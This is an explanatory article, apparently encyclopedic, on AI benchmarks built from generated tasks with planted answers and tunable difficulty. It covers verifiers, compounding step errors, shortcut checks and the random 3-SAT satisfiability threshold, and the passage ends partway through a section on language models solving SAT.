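# Synthetic tasks with planted answers and adjustable difficulty in AI evaluation

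## What a planted answer is

A planted answer is a correct answer that a test's designer set before any system attempted the task, either directly or by writing a rule or effect that determines it. Researchers use such tasks to measure AI systems, mostly language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore answer questions in ordinary words. A benchmark is a set of test problems with a way of scoring the replies. For most well-known benchmarks, people wrote or collected the questions one at a time and worked out the answers themselves. For the benchmarks described here, a program usually produces both, and the designer can make the problems larger or noisier by changing a number.

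Synthetic tasks with planted answers rely on two programs, a generator and a verifier. The generator takes a random seed (a number that starts off the program's random choices) and one or more difficulty settings, and returns a task, called an instance, together with its answer. A difficulty setting is a number, such as the length of a list, that the designer can change to try to make instances harder. The verifier takes a submitted answer and returns right or wrong. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) writes the generator as a function G that maps settings θ and a seed r to a problem p, and the verifier as a function V that maps a proposed solution s and the problem p to 1 or 0. A new seed gives a new problem, but the same settings and seed always give the same instance, so another laboratory can rebuild a test exactly.

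Planted answers matter most when the system being tested may be more capable than its testers. Testers who have to work out the answers themselves can grade only problems they can solve, whereas a designer who builds a problem around its answer knows that answer however hard the problem is to solve. This holds even if the designer is a weaker AI system. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the code for 418 small puzzle environments, each with its own generator and verifier, to train another model. They argue that the verifiers give reliable scores even on problems that the model that wrote them could not reason through in words.

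### A puzzle built from its solution

In a subset-sum puzzle, the system gets a list of whole numbers and a target, and must find a selection from the list that adds up to exactly the target. For example, the list might be 14, 23, 37, 41, 52, 58. The designer flips a coin for each number to decide whether to select it, and ends up with 23, 41 and 58, which add up to 122. The designer gives the system the list and the target of 122, but withholds the selection.

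Six numbers allow only 64 selections, so a patient person will find the answer. A hundred numbers allow about 10^30, but the designer needs only a hundred coin flips and at most 99 additions to plant an answer. The verifier only adds up the numbers in the reply, so neither the designer nor the verifier has to solve the puzzle. *A Generative Neural Annealer for Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) describes this procedure for its test problems, with n numbers drawn at random between 1 and 2^n, a range in which exhaustive search soon becomes infeasible as n grows.

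A planted answer may not be the only correct one. Suppose the coin flips had selected 37, 41 and 52, for a target of 130. Since 14 and 23 add up to 37, the selection 14, 23, 41 and 52 also reaches 130. A verifier that adds up the numbers in the reply accepts both selections, but one that compares the reply with the stored selection rejects the second, even though it is correct. The example's actual target, 122, has only one solution, as checking all 64 selections confirms, but a designer cannot check every selection from a hundred numbers.

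Computer scientists describe this gap between finding and checking an answer using the classes P and NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time proportional to some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku, which may take a long time to fill in but seconds to check. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, but the question was still publicly unresolved on 28 November 2026. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any of them would yield a fast method for all of NP. *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark from 25 NP-complete problems, including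 subset sum, because they are hard to solve and easy to verify. However, NP-completeness describes the worst instances as the size grows, so a particular instance generated from a random seed may be easy.

### Four ways the designer comes to know the answer

Choosing the answer first, as with the coins, works for problems of any size. It guarantees that a solution exists, but there may be others. Yang and colleagues note that this is true of the problems their generators produce.

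Many designers instead make the problem without an answer in mind and then run a solver on it, a conventional algorithm that finds answers by search. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, Waugh (2026) took 62,231 logic puzzles from a Japanese puzzle community and used a solver to confirm that each has exactly one solution. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, discards any candidate without a unique answer. Srivastava and colleagues keep puzzles with several solutions, list them all and accept any of them. A solver can show whether the answer is unique, which planting the answer first does not, but this method limits the size of the problems because the solver cannot finish past a certain size.

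An answer may also come from a simulation, in which the designer writes the laws of a small world, runs it, and asks what happens. *MindTopo* (2026), which tests reasoning about topological space, samples a state of such a world, shows the model a rendering of it, and derives the answer from the state, with no human labels. In a harder version of the task, the model must infer the law. The designer then has to make sure that the law is identifiable, meaning that the permitted observations are enough to single it out. Someone who sees only the numbers 2, 4, 8 cannot tell whether the rule doubles each number, which makes the next one 16, or computes n² − n + 2 for the nth number, which makes it 14. Even if the designer had doubling in mind, a reply of 14 fits the numbers shown.

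Finally, the designer can insert an effect into data. For example, the designer could draw recovery scores for invented patients at random around 100, then add five points to the score of every patient marked as treated. The true effect of treatment is then five points, but the difference between the treated and untreated averages may well be 4.6 or 5.8 because the random scores never balance perfectly. The verifier therefore has to accept answers within a margin, and with few patients or much noise the effect can't be identified at all. Real records, if the designer starts from them, may already contain an effect of their own.

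### Expert answers and open problems

The obvious alternative is to ask experts for the answers, but expert reviewers can miss errors. In FrontierMath, mathematicians write and review very hard problems. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, at first found errors in about one problem in 20 when it sent a random subsample for a second review. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected edition of June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), addressed errors in 42% of the problems, repairing 135 and removing 12. Most likely, closer checking with AI help found errors that expert reviewers had missed, and testers should expect this once the systems they test have caught up with them.

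Other expert-written tests also contain errors. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of graduate-level questions from many fields. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited its 230 physics questions and examined the 98 that the model was graded as getting wrong. It attributed 86 of these to errors in the benchmark and only 8 to the model. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed the whole exam, confirmed 668 items as correct and repaired 1,143. Eight models then scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average.

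Open problems have no answer key that could be wrong. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave language models 492 unproved conjectures about sequences of whole numbers and accepted only proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The best of the models run on the full set settled 30% of them at a budget of $50 per attempt. These are real discoveries, though mostly small ones, and planted puzzles cannot produce them. But only some conjectures suit this method. Other sets ask for an object, such as a graph with some property, that is hard to find and easy to check. For one of these sets, the designers estimate that 10 to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. A system that fails on such a problem may be weak, or the problem may be impossible. *OEIS Open* avoids this ambiguity by also accepting a proof that the conjecture is false, and planted problems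 avoid it because they are known to have a solution.

When no program can check an answer, people have to. *UQ* (2025) collected unsolved questions, screened models' answers with an automatic validator, and asked experts and the original askers to judge those that passed. They managed to judge answers to 91 of the 144 questions and found correct answers to 10.

### Budgets, harnesses and leaked answers

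A model's score on a puzzle also depends on its token budget, the limit on how many tokens (words or parts of words) it may produce while working on a task. Many current systems are reasoning models, language models trained to write out long working before they answer, and that working uses up the budget. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks from peg to peg, n disks take 2^n − 1 moves, and Srivastava and colleagues estimate about 12 tokens per move. Eight disks then need about 3,000 tokens, and 17 need about 1.6 million, more than the one million that Epoch AI allows for each FrontierMath problem. A model that understood the method perfectly would still fail under that limit if it had to write out every move.

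The harness is the software around a model that controls what the model can see, remember and use. Waugh tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, on the same 30 puzzles in two ways. The model solved none when it had to give the whole solution in one reply, and 30% when the harness let it make one move at a time and reported which rule a move had broken. The second setup in effect let the model use the verifier while solving, and it is not obvious which figure better describes the model's ability at logic puzzles.

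Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training text, which lets the model recall answers it should work out. Generators have a clear advantage here. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that with more than 10^15 possible instances per task and fewer than 10^12 training examples, the chance of an exact match stays below one in a thousand. The calculation is sound, but for their logic-formula puzzles they give only "more than 10^12" instances, a figure too low for the same calculation to guarantee anything. It also doesn't cover a model that has learned the general method from similar puzzles. Srivastava and colleagues count this as genuine learning, which seems fair for a test of method but less so for a test of how a model copes with something new.

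### From a score to an ability

Suppose a system scores well on a planted test at a high difficulty setting. A reader can conclude that the system has the ability the test targets, and will show it in real work, only if four premises hold.

1. The planted answer is the only right one. Against this, a different answer may fit equally well, as with the target of 130, or the planted answer may simply be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined RuleArena Tax, whose tasks ask for a tax calculation under written rules. The program that produced the answers had left out an instruction that one line may not fall below zero, and putting it back changed 27 of 300 answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a subtler fault, in tests that pair a deliberately short "correct" reply with a detailed one into which the designer has inserted a flaw. The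 short reply can still be the worse of the two.

2. Turning up the difficulty setting makes the task harder for the system tested. The doubt is that what looks harder to a designer may not be harder for a model. *ArgGYM* (2026), a generator of problems about conflicting arguments, describes its own fifteen levels as "structural richness rather than calibrated difficulty". In *Agentick* (2026), a suite of 37 decision-making tasks, the settings did work as intended: average success across four quite different agents fell at every step, from 55% on the easiest level to 17% on the hardest. So the premise holds for some generators, and the designer has to measure in order to know for which.

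3. No system can reach a high score without the intended ability. The doubt here concerns shortcuts, which are ways to score well without the ability the task is meant to test. Guessing is the simplest, and to block it Yang and colleagues ask for an actual solution where a yes or no would have done. Tools are harder to rule out. A model that can run code may hand a puzzle to a solver and report the result, and Srivastava and colleagues found that GPT-5's accuracy fell by 16.81% when it had no tools. Whether calling a solver counts as a shortcut depends on whether the test was meant to measure reasoning or getting the job done.

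4. The ability carries over to real work. This is a question of ecological validity, of how well a result on a test task holds for the real tasks it stands for. Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, a suite of generators for logic, planning and similar formal problems, think it plausible that the skills involved would help with legal reasoning or with judging scientific hypotheses, and state that they have not tested this. A direct test is often out of reach. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out, fully open-ended writing often has neither a unique right answer nor a rule by which a program could check it. For work of that kind nobody can plant an answer, and a planted test says something about it only if this last premise is true.

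## What it means to make a task harder

A higher difficulty setting may not make a task harder for the system tested, so *NOLLI*, a set of English and Korean puzzles, set difficulty by a reference model's scores. For each of 15 puzzle types, it adjusted the generator until the model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored about 75% on an easy tier, 50% on a medium tier and 25% on a hard tier. In seven of the types, the most obvious measure of puzzle size did not grow from easy to hard. In a puzzle about Korean kinship terms, the chain of relations to follow shrank from four or five links to two or three, while the model's score fell from 77% to 31%. The hard version hid the chain among 112 lines of irrelevant dialogue instead of 15, and more often asked about close relatives whose Korean terms differ only subtly.

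Measured difficulty also depends on the model being tested. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) distinguishes between human difficulty, which is estimated from answers much as chess ratings are estimated from games, and a model's expected success rate, which is the chance that it answers a question correctly in one attempt. On *NOLLI*, the difficulty tiers mostly kept their order when other models were tested. Among the 12 models that scored above 3% overall, accuracy fell from easy to hard in 255 of 300 model-task pairs. Scores still differed widely between models, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaging 85% and the Korean model Solar-100B averaging 14%.

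Most designers use a few kinds of difficulty setting, each of which demands something different from the system. The examples in the table come from *NOLLI* and two other works. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) gave models simple problems about lists of varying length. In *Openhagen Worlds*, Lorup (2026) built 27 families of simulated experiments in which an agent (a model that acts over many turns) must discover a hidden truth.

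| Setting | Example | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Add 500 numbers instead of 2 (Laber and colleagues) | Long, accurate bookkeeping |
| Depth of reasoning | Undo two layers of cipher instead of one (*NOLLI*) | Using one result to get the next |
| Distractors | Add 11 irrelevant columns to a data table (*NOLLI*) | Picking out what matters |
| Hypothesis space | Find up to two fake coins among 19 instead of one (Lorup) | Keeping track of many possible answers |
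| Noise | Make one or two test results false (Lorup) | Weighing evidence that may be wrong |
| Experiment budget | Allow only five tests for 32 samples (Lorup) | Planning each test |

The last row comes from a group-testing task. One of 32 samples is contaminated, and the agent has five tests to find it. Each test checks a group of samples and comes back positive if the contaminated one is in the group. Five tests with two outcomes each can distinguish at most 2^5 = 32 cases, so the agent has to split the remaining candidates in half every time. With a sixth test, it could make one poor split and still succeed. With a thirty-third sample and only five tests, no strategy could guarantee finding the contaminated one, so success would depend partly on luck.

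### How small errors add up

Size is the easiest setting to raise, and its effect on the score is easy to misread. Suppose a task takes n steps, the system has a chance e of getting any one step wrong, errors are independent, and a single error spoils the answer. The chance of getting the first step right is 1 − e, the chance of getting the first two right is (1 − e)², and the chance of getting all n right is

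(1 − e)^n

If a system has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, it completes 10 steps without error 90% of the time and 100 steps 37% of the time. On the same assumptions, it solves the Tower of Hanoi 73% of the time with five disks (31 moves), 8% with eight (255 moves) and less than 1% with nine (511 moves). Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, although the error rate per move is constant. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) says that its own lengthened problems "do not become more difficult, just more tedious".

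The formula assumes that nothing checks the work along the way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analysed a procedure that checks each step and, if the check fails, retries from the last accepted result. In their hypothetical 100-step example, the checker rejects half of all attempts, and at most one accepted result in 5,000 is wrong. With up to 12 tries per step, the procedure finishes correctly more than 95% of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. Without a checker, a system that got each step right half the time would almost never finish correctly. Extra tries can't make up for a poor checker. If later steps cannot repair an error, 95% success over 100 steps requires that no more than about one accepted result in 2,000 be wrong. A harness that allows checking can therefore make an unchanged model's failure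 rate rise more slowly as steps are added.

Measured curves often have roughly the compounding shape. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found that reasoning models kept their average error below 1% when following chains of equivalences, but that errors still multiplied as the chains grew. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine older models on four synthetic tasks. The compounding curve fitted better than a straight line or a threshold in 28 of 36 pairings of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some length and then dropped sharply.

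Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, and concluded that agents become more error-prone as they go. The drop alone doesn't show this, because an agent usually carries a wrong result forward after a mistake, so its later steps are wrong too. Accuracy would fall along the run even if the chance of a new mistake never changed.

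Mixing easy and hard tasks distorts the curve in the opposite direction. Suppose half the tasks in a test have a 0.1% chance of error per step and the other half have a 5% chance. Average success is 79% at 10 steps, 46% at 100 and 41% at 200. Success falls only five points between 100 and 200 steps because the system already fails nearly all the error-prone tasks at 100 steps, but this can look as if it makes fewer errors per step on longer tasks.

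In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that an agent's risk of failure per minute of human working time is roughly constant, so that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord withdrew the suggestion in 2026 because newer fits showed the risk falling as a task goes on. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Zhao proved that such fits cannot show whether the risk falls within a task, since a mixture of tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task help to separate the two explanations. In data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task agents can complete, these runs suggested that the risk rises during a task for several models, though this result depends on assumptions that the data cannot verify. Zhao concludes that a firm answer needs the same task at several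 lengths. A generator with a size setting can produce these versions.

### A fitted failure curve

Laber and colleagues ran such an experiment with five models of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models had to add up a list of numbers, decide whether a string of brackets nests properly, say whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, and look up the item at a given position in a list. For each task the authors generated 100 instances at each of 12 sizes between 2 and 500. They fitted the curve

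p(n) = p_inf + (p_0 − p_inf) · exp(−n/v)

where p(n) is the chance of solving an instance of size n, p_0 the chance at a hypothetical size of zero, and p_inf the chance that remains on very large instances. The scale v is the size at which the part of the score above p_inf has shrunk to about 37% of its starting value. If p_0 is 1 and p_inf is 0, this is almost exactly the compounding curve, with v close to 1/e.

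For addition, v grew from 26 in the smallest model to 364 in the largest. If errors compound, the smallest model slipped on about one number in 26 and the largest on about one in 364. Across the family, doubling the parameters multiplied v by about 1.61, so doubling v took about 2.7 times as many parameters. Growth was not steady on the lookup task, where the fit gave a v of 615 for the model with 14 billion parameters, 287 for the one with 32 billion and 679 for the largest. The five models also started from different base models, so they differed in more than size.

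These are small models from early 2025, so their v is a poor guide to what systems of late 2026 can handle. The form of the curve is more likely to hold for newer models than the numbers are, although a good fit doesn't prove that errors compound step by step. Laber and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if the model was still working after 75,000 tokens, which adds a different kind of failure on long instances.

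### Shortcuts and the calibration gate

On yes-or-no tasks, p_inf comes from guessing. For long bracket strings, the larger models levelled off near 50 right answers out of 100, which is what guessing gives. The smaller ones fell to nearly zero because they often gave no answer. With p_0 = 1 and p_inf = 0.5, a model scores 68% at size v, although its margin over guessing has shrunk to 37% of its starting value.

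A generator can also create subtler shortcuts by accident. Laber and colleagues made their badly nested strings by deleting one bracket from a good string of even length. Every bad string therefore had an odd length, and a system could have answered by checking only that. Replacing a bracket with one of another type would have removed the cue. Almost all the larger models' answers contained the word "stack", the name of the standard method for checking nesting, and the researchers took this as evidence that the models did the intended work. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, since a model can name a method and still answer on other grounds.

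Lorup tests for shortcuts before admitting a difficulty level to the suite. Three kinds of scripted program attempt 64 instances of the level, seeing only what an agent would see:

- An oracle keeps a list of every hypothesis that still fits the evidence, or a probability for each, runs the experiment that best splits them, and answers when one remains. It must solve at least 0.75 of the instances.
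- A naive policy is the strongest plausible strategy that does no deduction, such as probing in a fixed order. It may solve at most 0.25.
- Shortcut policies follow particular habits, such as measuring only at the two safety limits or submitting the right answer to another instance. Each one that counts towards the gate may solve at most 0.35.

The oracle's minimum shows that the level can be solved within its budget, and the two maximums show that luck and known tricks don't get far. On the easiest group-testing level, the oracle solved every instance and the naive policy solved 0.19 of them. Testing five samples singly and guessing if none is positive would be expected to succeed about as often, 6 times in 32. The oracle can also help show what a level demands. In some families, Lorup ran every allowed experiment in a fixed order and left only the analysis to the oracle. This solved 0.98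 to 1.00 of the instances in a family about telling chemical or physical mechanisms apart, where the analysis is the hard part, but only 0.02 to 0.28 in a rule-guessing family, where the agent must choose its experiments well.

All 178 levels in the suite passed the gate, but a test on 64 instances can be passed by chance. A shortcut that truly works 40% of the time would score under the 0.35 limit in about one test in five. Lorup ran the harder levels on two separate sets of instances, which cuts that chance to about one in 20. The larger problem, which Lorup acknowledges, is that the gate can only catch shortcuts that somebody has thought of and written down.

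Training can also make a model use a weak shortcut more often. Lorup trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the suite, including a family about cause and effect. On questions about the joint effect of two causes, the share of episodes in which the model answered from passive observations, without running an experiment, rose from 5 of 23 to 19 of 24. Such answers are right on only 7 to 16% of instances, well below the gate's limits, but this model succeeded so rarely that guessing from observation worked nearly as well as anything else it could do.

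### What a level measures under a budget

Lorup's harder levels, called the frontier tier, are either single questions that need a richer inference or campaigns in which the agent must commit three, five or at least eight answers in turn about one hidden system. A campaign counts as solved only if every answer is right. In the longest campaigns, old results disappear from view and the agent must keep notes. The table gives results on 84 instances, one from each of 14 families at each of six levels, and separately on the 14 that are campaigns of eight or more stages.

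| System | All 84 instances | 14 longest campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted oracle | 79 | 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 71 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, maximum effort, up to 393,216 tokens per call | 57 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, default effort, up to 16,384 tokens per call | 32 | 2 |

The two rows for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are for the same model on the same instances. It solved 32 under the tight budget and 57 under the generous one, so more than half of its shortfall against the oracle came from the test conditions. The second run raised both the reasoning effort and the token limit, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, since superseded, ran in a different harness, and Lorup set no token limit for it, so its lead over Flash is not due only to the difference between the models.

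The longest campaigns stayed hard even with a generous budget. With the tight budget, Flash solved 96% of five-stage group-testing campaigns and 6% of those with eight stages, once older results left the visible record. Lorup then tried harder candidates on GPT-6.1 Sol. Adding hidden structure to a single question, such as one or two false results in group testing, produced levels that passed the gate, but the model solved 7 or 8 of every 8 instances. Longer campaigns were much harder for it. With 20 batches of suspect coins, it solved 1 of 8 while the oracle solved all 8. The model failed these long campaigns because of planning and memory. In every failure it used up its experiments, and in 29 of 32 it wrote fewer notes than the notebook could hold.

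Flash's scores on the frontier tier probably understate its ability somewhat, because Lorup chose the levels partly by how often Flash failed them. Each family has one instance per level, so the figures can be used to compare overall totals but not individual families.

### Floors and ceilings

A test separates two systems only where at least one of them sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Suppose one system has a 1% chance of error per step and another has a 0.5% chance. They succeed on 90% and 95% of 10-step tasks, 37% and 61% of 100-step tasks, and almost 0% and 0.7% of 1,000-step tasks. The first system is twice as likely to make an error at each step, but the difference is clear only at 100 steps. Both score near the maximum at 10 steps and near zero at 1,000.

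A flat line at the bottom or top of the scale is easy to mistake for stability. In Mittal's study, one model with about a billion parameters scored zero on a task that required following a hidden chain, at every length from 2 hops to 16, so its score could not fall any further as the chain grew. For the same reason, *NOLLI* left three models with overall accuracy below 3% out of its comparisons between languages. At the other end, GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 45 of the basic instances it attempted in Lorup's 15 main families, which shows that it is good at them but not how much harder they could become before it failed.

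Guessing sets a floor of 50% on balanced yes-or-no questions. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* notes that larger instances of its tasks also make educated guesses less likely to succeed, so increasing the size can lower the score both because the problem is harder to solve and because the answer is harder to guess. Noise can lower the ceiling below 100%, because the permitted evidence sometimes leaves two answers equally likely. Lorup therefore measures a model's room for improvement against the oracle's score on the same instances, 79 of 84 here, rather than a perfect score.

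### When no human can solve the instance

People usually judge a problem's difficulty by human performance, such as how many students solve it or how long an expert takes. METR's measure of task length is also based on human working time. These measures can't be applied to an instance that no human can solve, even though its planted answer is known.

Some instances can still be ranked by difficulty. If a larger task contains all of a smaller one, the verifier accepts only answers that are right in every part, and the conditions for the smaller task stay the same, then no system can succeed more often on the larger task than on the smaller one. For example, an eight-stage campaign is at least as hard as its own first five stages. This ranking doesn't show how much harder the larger task is, and it doesn't apply when the designer changes the task in some other way, as with the shorter kinship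 chains and longer dialogue in *NOLLI*.

A scripted oracle's success rate does not measure difficulty either. Lorup's oracle solved between 0.91 and 0.94 of the instances at every level of the frontier tier, while Flash under its tight budget fell from 0.49 on the easiest of the harder single questions to 0.11 on the longest campaigns. The oracle's success does prove that an instance can be solved with the permitted evidence and experiments, which is useful when people cannot check this by attempting the task themselves.

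For such instances, "harder" has to mean harder for a named system, in a given harness and with a given token budget. If the system's score falls as the difficulty setting rises, the planted answer shows that its replies are wrong. The designer still has to find out whether the system lacked the ability, lost track of its notes, made a single mistake in a thousand repetitive steps or ran out of tokens. For puzzles that a conventional solver can attack, the solver's running time is another measure of difficulty, and it doesn't depend on people or language models.

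## Random logic formulas and the satisfiability threshold

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is a standard example of a puzzle whose difficulty researchers measure by a solver's running time. The task is to set each variable in a formula to true or false so that the whole formula comes out true. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause contains a few literals, which are variables with or without "not" in front. A clause holds if at least one of its literals is true, and every clause must hold. Here is a formula with three variables and three clauses:

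(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or c)

Setting all three variables to true satisfies the formula. Each clause rules out exactly one of the eight possible assignments, the one that makes all three of its literals false. The three clauses here rule out three different assignments, so five solutions remain. A formula with all eight possible clauses on a, b and c would rule out every assignment and be unsatisfiable.

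In 3-SAT, every clause has three literals. The problem is NP-complete, and many scheduling, packing and configuration problems translate into it. A generator makes a random formula with n variables and m clauses by picking three different variables for each clause and negating each one with probability 1/2. The ratio m/n is the clause density, so 300 clauses on 75 variables have a density of 4. A solver then has to label each formula as satisfiable or unsatisfiable, unless the designer builds the formula around a hidden solution.

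### Counting the expected solutions

Take one fixed assignment. A random clause fails under it only if all three literals are false, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The assignment therefore satisfies one clause with probability 7/8 and all m clauses with probability (7/8)^m. There are 2^n assignments, so the expected number of solutions is

2^n × (7/8)^m

With density α, m equals αn and the expression becomes (2 × (7/8)^α)^n. The expected number of solutions shrinks towards zero as n grows if 2 × (7/8)^α is below 1, which happens when α is greater than ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. The chance that a formula has any solution cannot exceed the expected number of solutions, so above this density almost every large formula is unsatisfiable. This argument is called a first-moment bound. For 75 variables at density 5.5, the expected number is below 0.05, so fewer than one formula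 in 20 has a solution.

A large expected number of solutions doesn't show that most formulas have one. If one formula in a thousand has a million solutions and the others have none, the average is a thousand. Random 3-SAT behaves like this at densities between about 4.27 and 5.19. At density 4.5, the expected number of solutions grows as about 1.097^n, but almost every large formula has none.

### What is proved about the threshold

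The satisfiability threshold is the density at which large formulas switch from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable. For 3-SAT it is about 4.267. Physicists calculated this value with the cavity method, which was developed for disordered magnetic materials and has not been proven correct in general.

Until 2026 nobody had proved that random 3-SAT has a fixed threshold. Friedgut had shown in 1999 that the transition from satisfiable to unsatisfiable becomes sharp as n grows, but its location could still have varied with n. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) reports that Carenini proved a fixed threshold exists for every clause length, and that an internal OpenAI model found a different proof shortly afterward.

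OpenAI's proof adds clauses one at a time and tracks when the formula becomes unsatisfiable. It relies on frozen variables, which have the same value in every solution. A new clause removes the last solutions only if all three of its variables are frozen and each of its literals is false at the frozen value. If f of the n variables are frozen, the chance of this is (f/2n)^3, which is 1 in 1,000 when 20 of 100 variables are frozen and 64 in 1,000 when 80 are. By limiting the average number of frozen variables, the proof shows that formulas of the same size become unsatisfiable at nearly the same density. It then compares a large formula with two smaller ones that divide up its variables and clauses. The large formula is at least as likely to be satisfiable as the two smaller ones are to both be satisfiable, so the density at which it becomes unsatisfiable can't be much lower than theirs. These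 densities must therefore approach a limit as n grows.

The proof does not give the value of that limit. In *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, Vorobyev (2026) proved that formulas at density 4.268 are almost always unsatisfiable, and checked the proof in Lean. Earlier upper bounds were 5.19 from counting, then 4.506 and 4.4898. The best lower bound that Vorobyev lists, 3.52, is much further from the calculated value of 4.267. Lower bounds for 3-SAT come from analysing simple algorithms, because if an algorithm nearly always finds a solution at some density, nearly all formulas at that density must be satisfiable. The earliest such bound, 1.63, used an algorithm that looks for variables appearing only with "not" or only without it, and sets them to satisfy their clauses, according to *The Satisfiability Threshold of Random 3-SAT Is at Least 3.52* (2003).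 The threshold for 3-SAT therefore lies between 3.52 and 4.268. The value 4.267 has not been proved, and mathematicians have proved the corresponding calculated values only for problems with long clauses.

### Easy, hard, easy

A typical solver picks a variable, guesses its value, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. At low density there are many solutions, and most guesses lead to one. At high density contradictions appear after a few guesses, so the solver can quickly rule out large groups of assignments. Near the threshold there are few solutions, if any, and contradictions appear only after many guesses. As clauses are added, the solver's effort therefore rises to a peak near the threshold and then falls. *Microscopic Structure of Random 3-SAT* (2026) similarly attributes the easy phases to abundant valid search paths at low density and to variables that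 force immediate contradictions at high density.

Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor drew attention to such transitions in 1991. *The Asymptotic Order of the Random k-SAT Threshold* (2002) attributes much of the popularity of random k-SAT, the general version with k literals per clause, to experiments in which Selman, Mitchell and Levesque ran practical algorithms on random 3-SAT formulas.

Clause density appealed to people who test AI systems as a way to set difficulty, because a designer can keep the number of variables fixed, generate as many new formulas as needed, and know in advance where a solver will struggle. Unlike formulas that engineers produce, these also require no subject knowledge. But adding clauses also makes the formula longer, reduces the number of solutions, and changes the share of formulas that are satisfiable. Any of these changes may affect a model's score, and only an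 experiment that varies density and solver effort separately can show which ones do.

Recent theory has not changed this pattern in practice. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve the worst 3-SAT formulas must grow exponentially with n. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it. Anthropic's algorithm, published in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), was found by a Claude model and checked in Lean. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm searches every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

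### Tests with up to ten variables

In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024) tested language models across the transition. They generated 60,000 formulas with at most 10 variables and densities from 1 to 11, and tested the models on a sample of about 6,000. In one version, each clause became a diner who likes some foods and dislikes others, and the model had to choose an order that satisfied everyone. They mainly tested GPT-4 Turbo, but also other models including Llama 2 70B, Mixtral, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and PaLM 2. GPT-4 Turbo did well at low and high densities, but its accuracy dropped to about 10% around the threshold when it had to supply an assignment. The other models did badly at high densities as well.

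These models are now of historical interest, and the pattern is weaker evidence about reasoning than it looks. Ten variables have only 1,024 possible assignments, so no formula in the test is hard for a conventional solver. A model could also reproduce the pattern without searching. At low density, it could choose whatever satisfies the most diners, which often works because there are many solutions. At high density, it could answer that no solution exists, which is nearly always right. Neither strategy works well at densities in between. The researchers found that GPT-4 Turbo did better on formulas with more solutions, whether or not they were near the threshold.

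The updated study, *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025), used about 5,000 formulas of the same sizes. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 again fell to about 10% accuracy around the threshold. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored higher there than the other four did on the easy formulas, and its accuracy did not depend on the number of solutions. Its written working included guesses, backtracking and other standard solver techniques. R1 could use up to 32,000 tokens for working, while the others had limits between 8,000 and 16,000, which may explain part of its lead. It still made mistakes, such as stopping the search too early or checking only 47 of 48 clauses.

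The number of tokens R1 produced rose with density and stayed high even where formulas become easy for solvers again. The researchers attribute this to R1 trying several approaches before concluding that a formula has no solution. The length of a model's reasoning is therefore a poor sign of how hard a formula is for a solver.

### Calling everything satisfiable

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, on formulas with 75 variables, enough for a solver's effort to peak visibly near the threshold. The test set had 320 formulas at each of five densities (3.5, 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5), with correct answers found by the solver MiniSat. Each model had to say whether the formula was satisfiable, give a solution if so, and report how many decision points and backtracking steps it had used.

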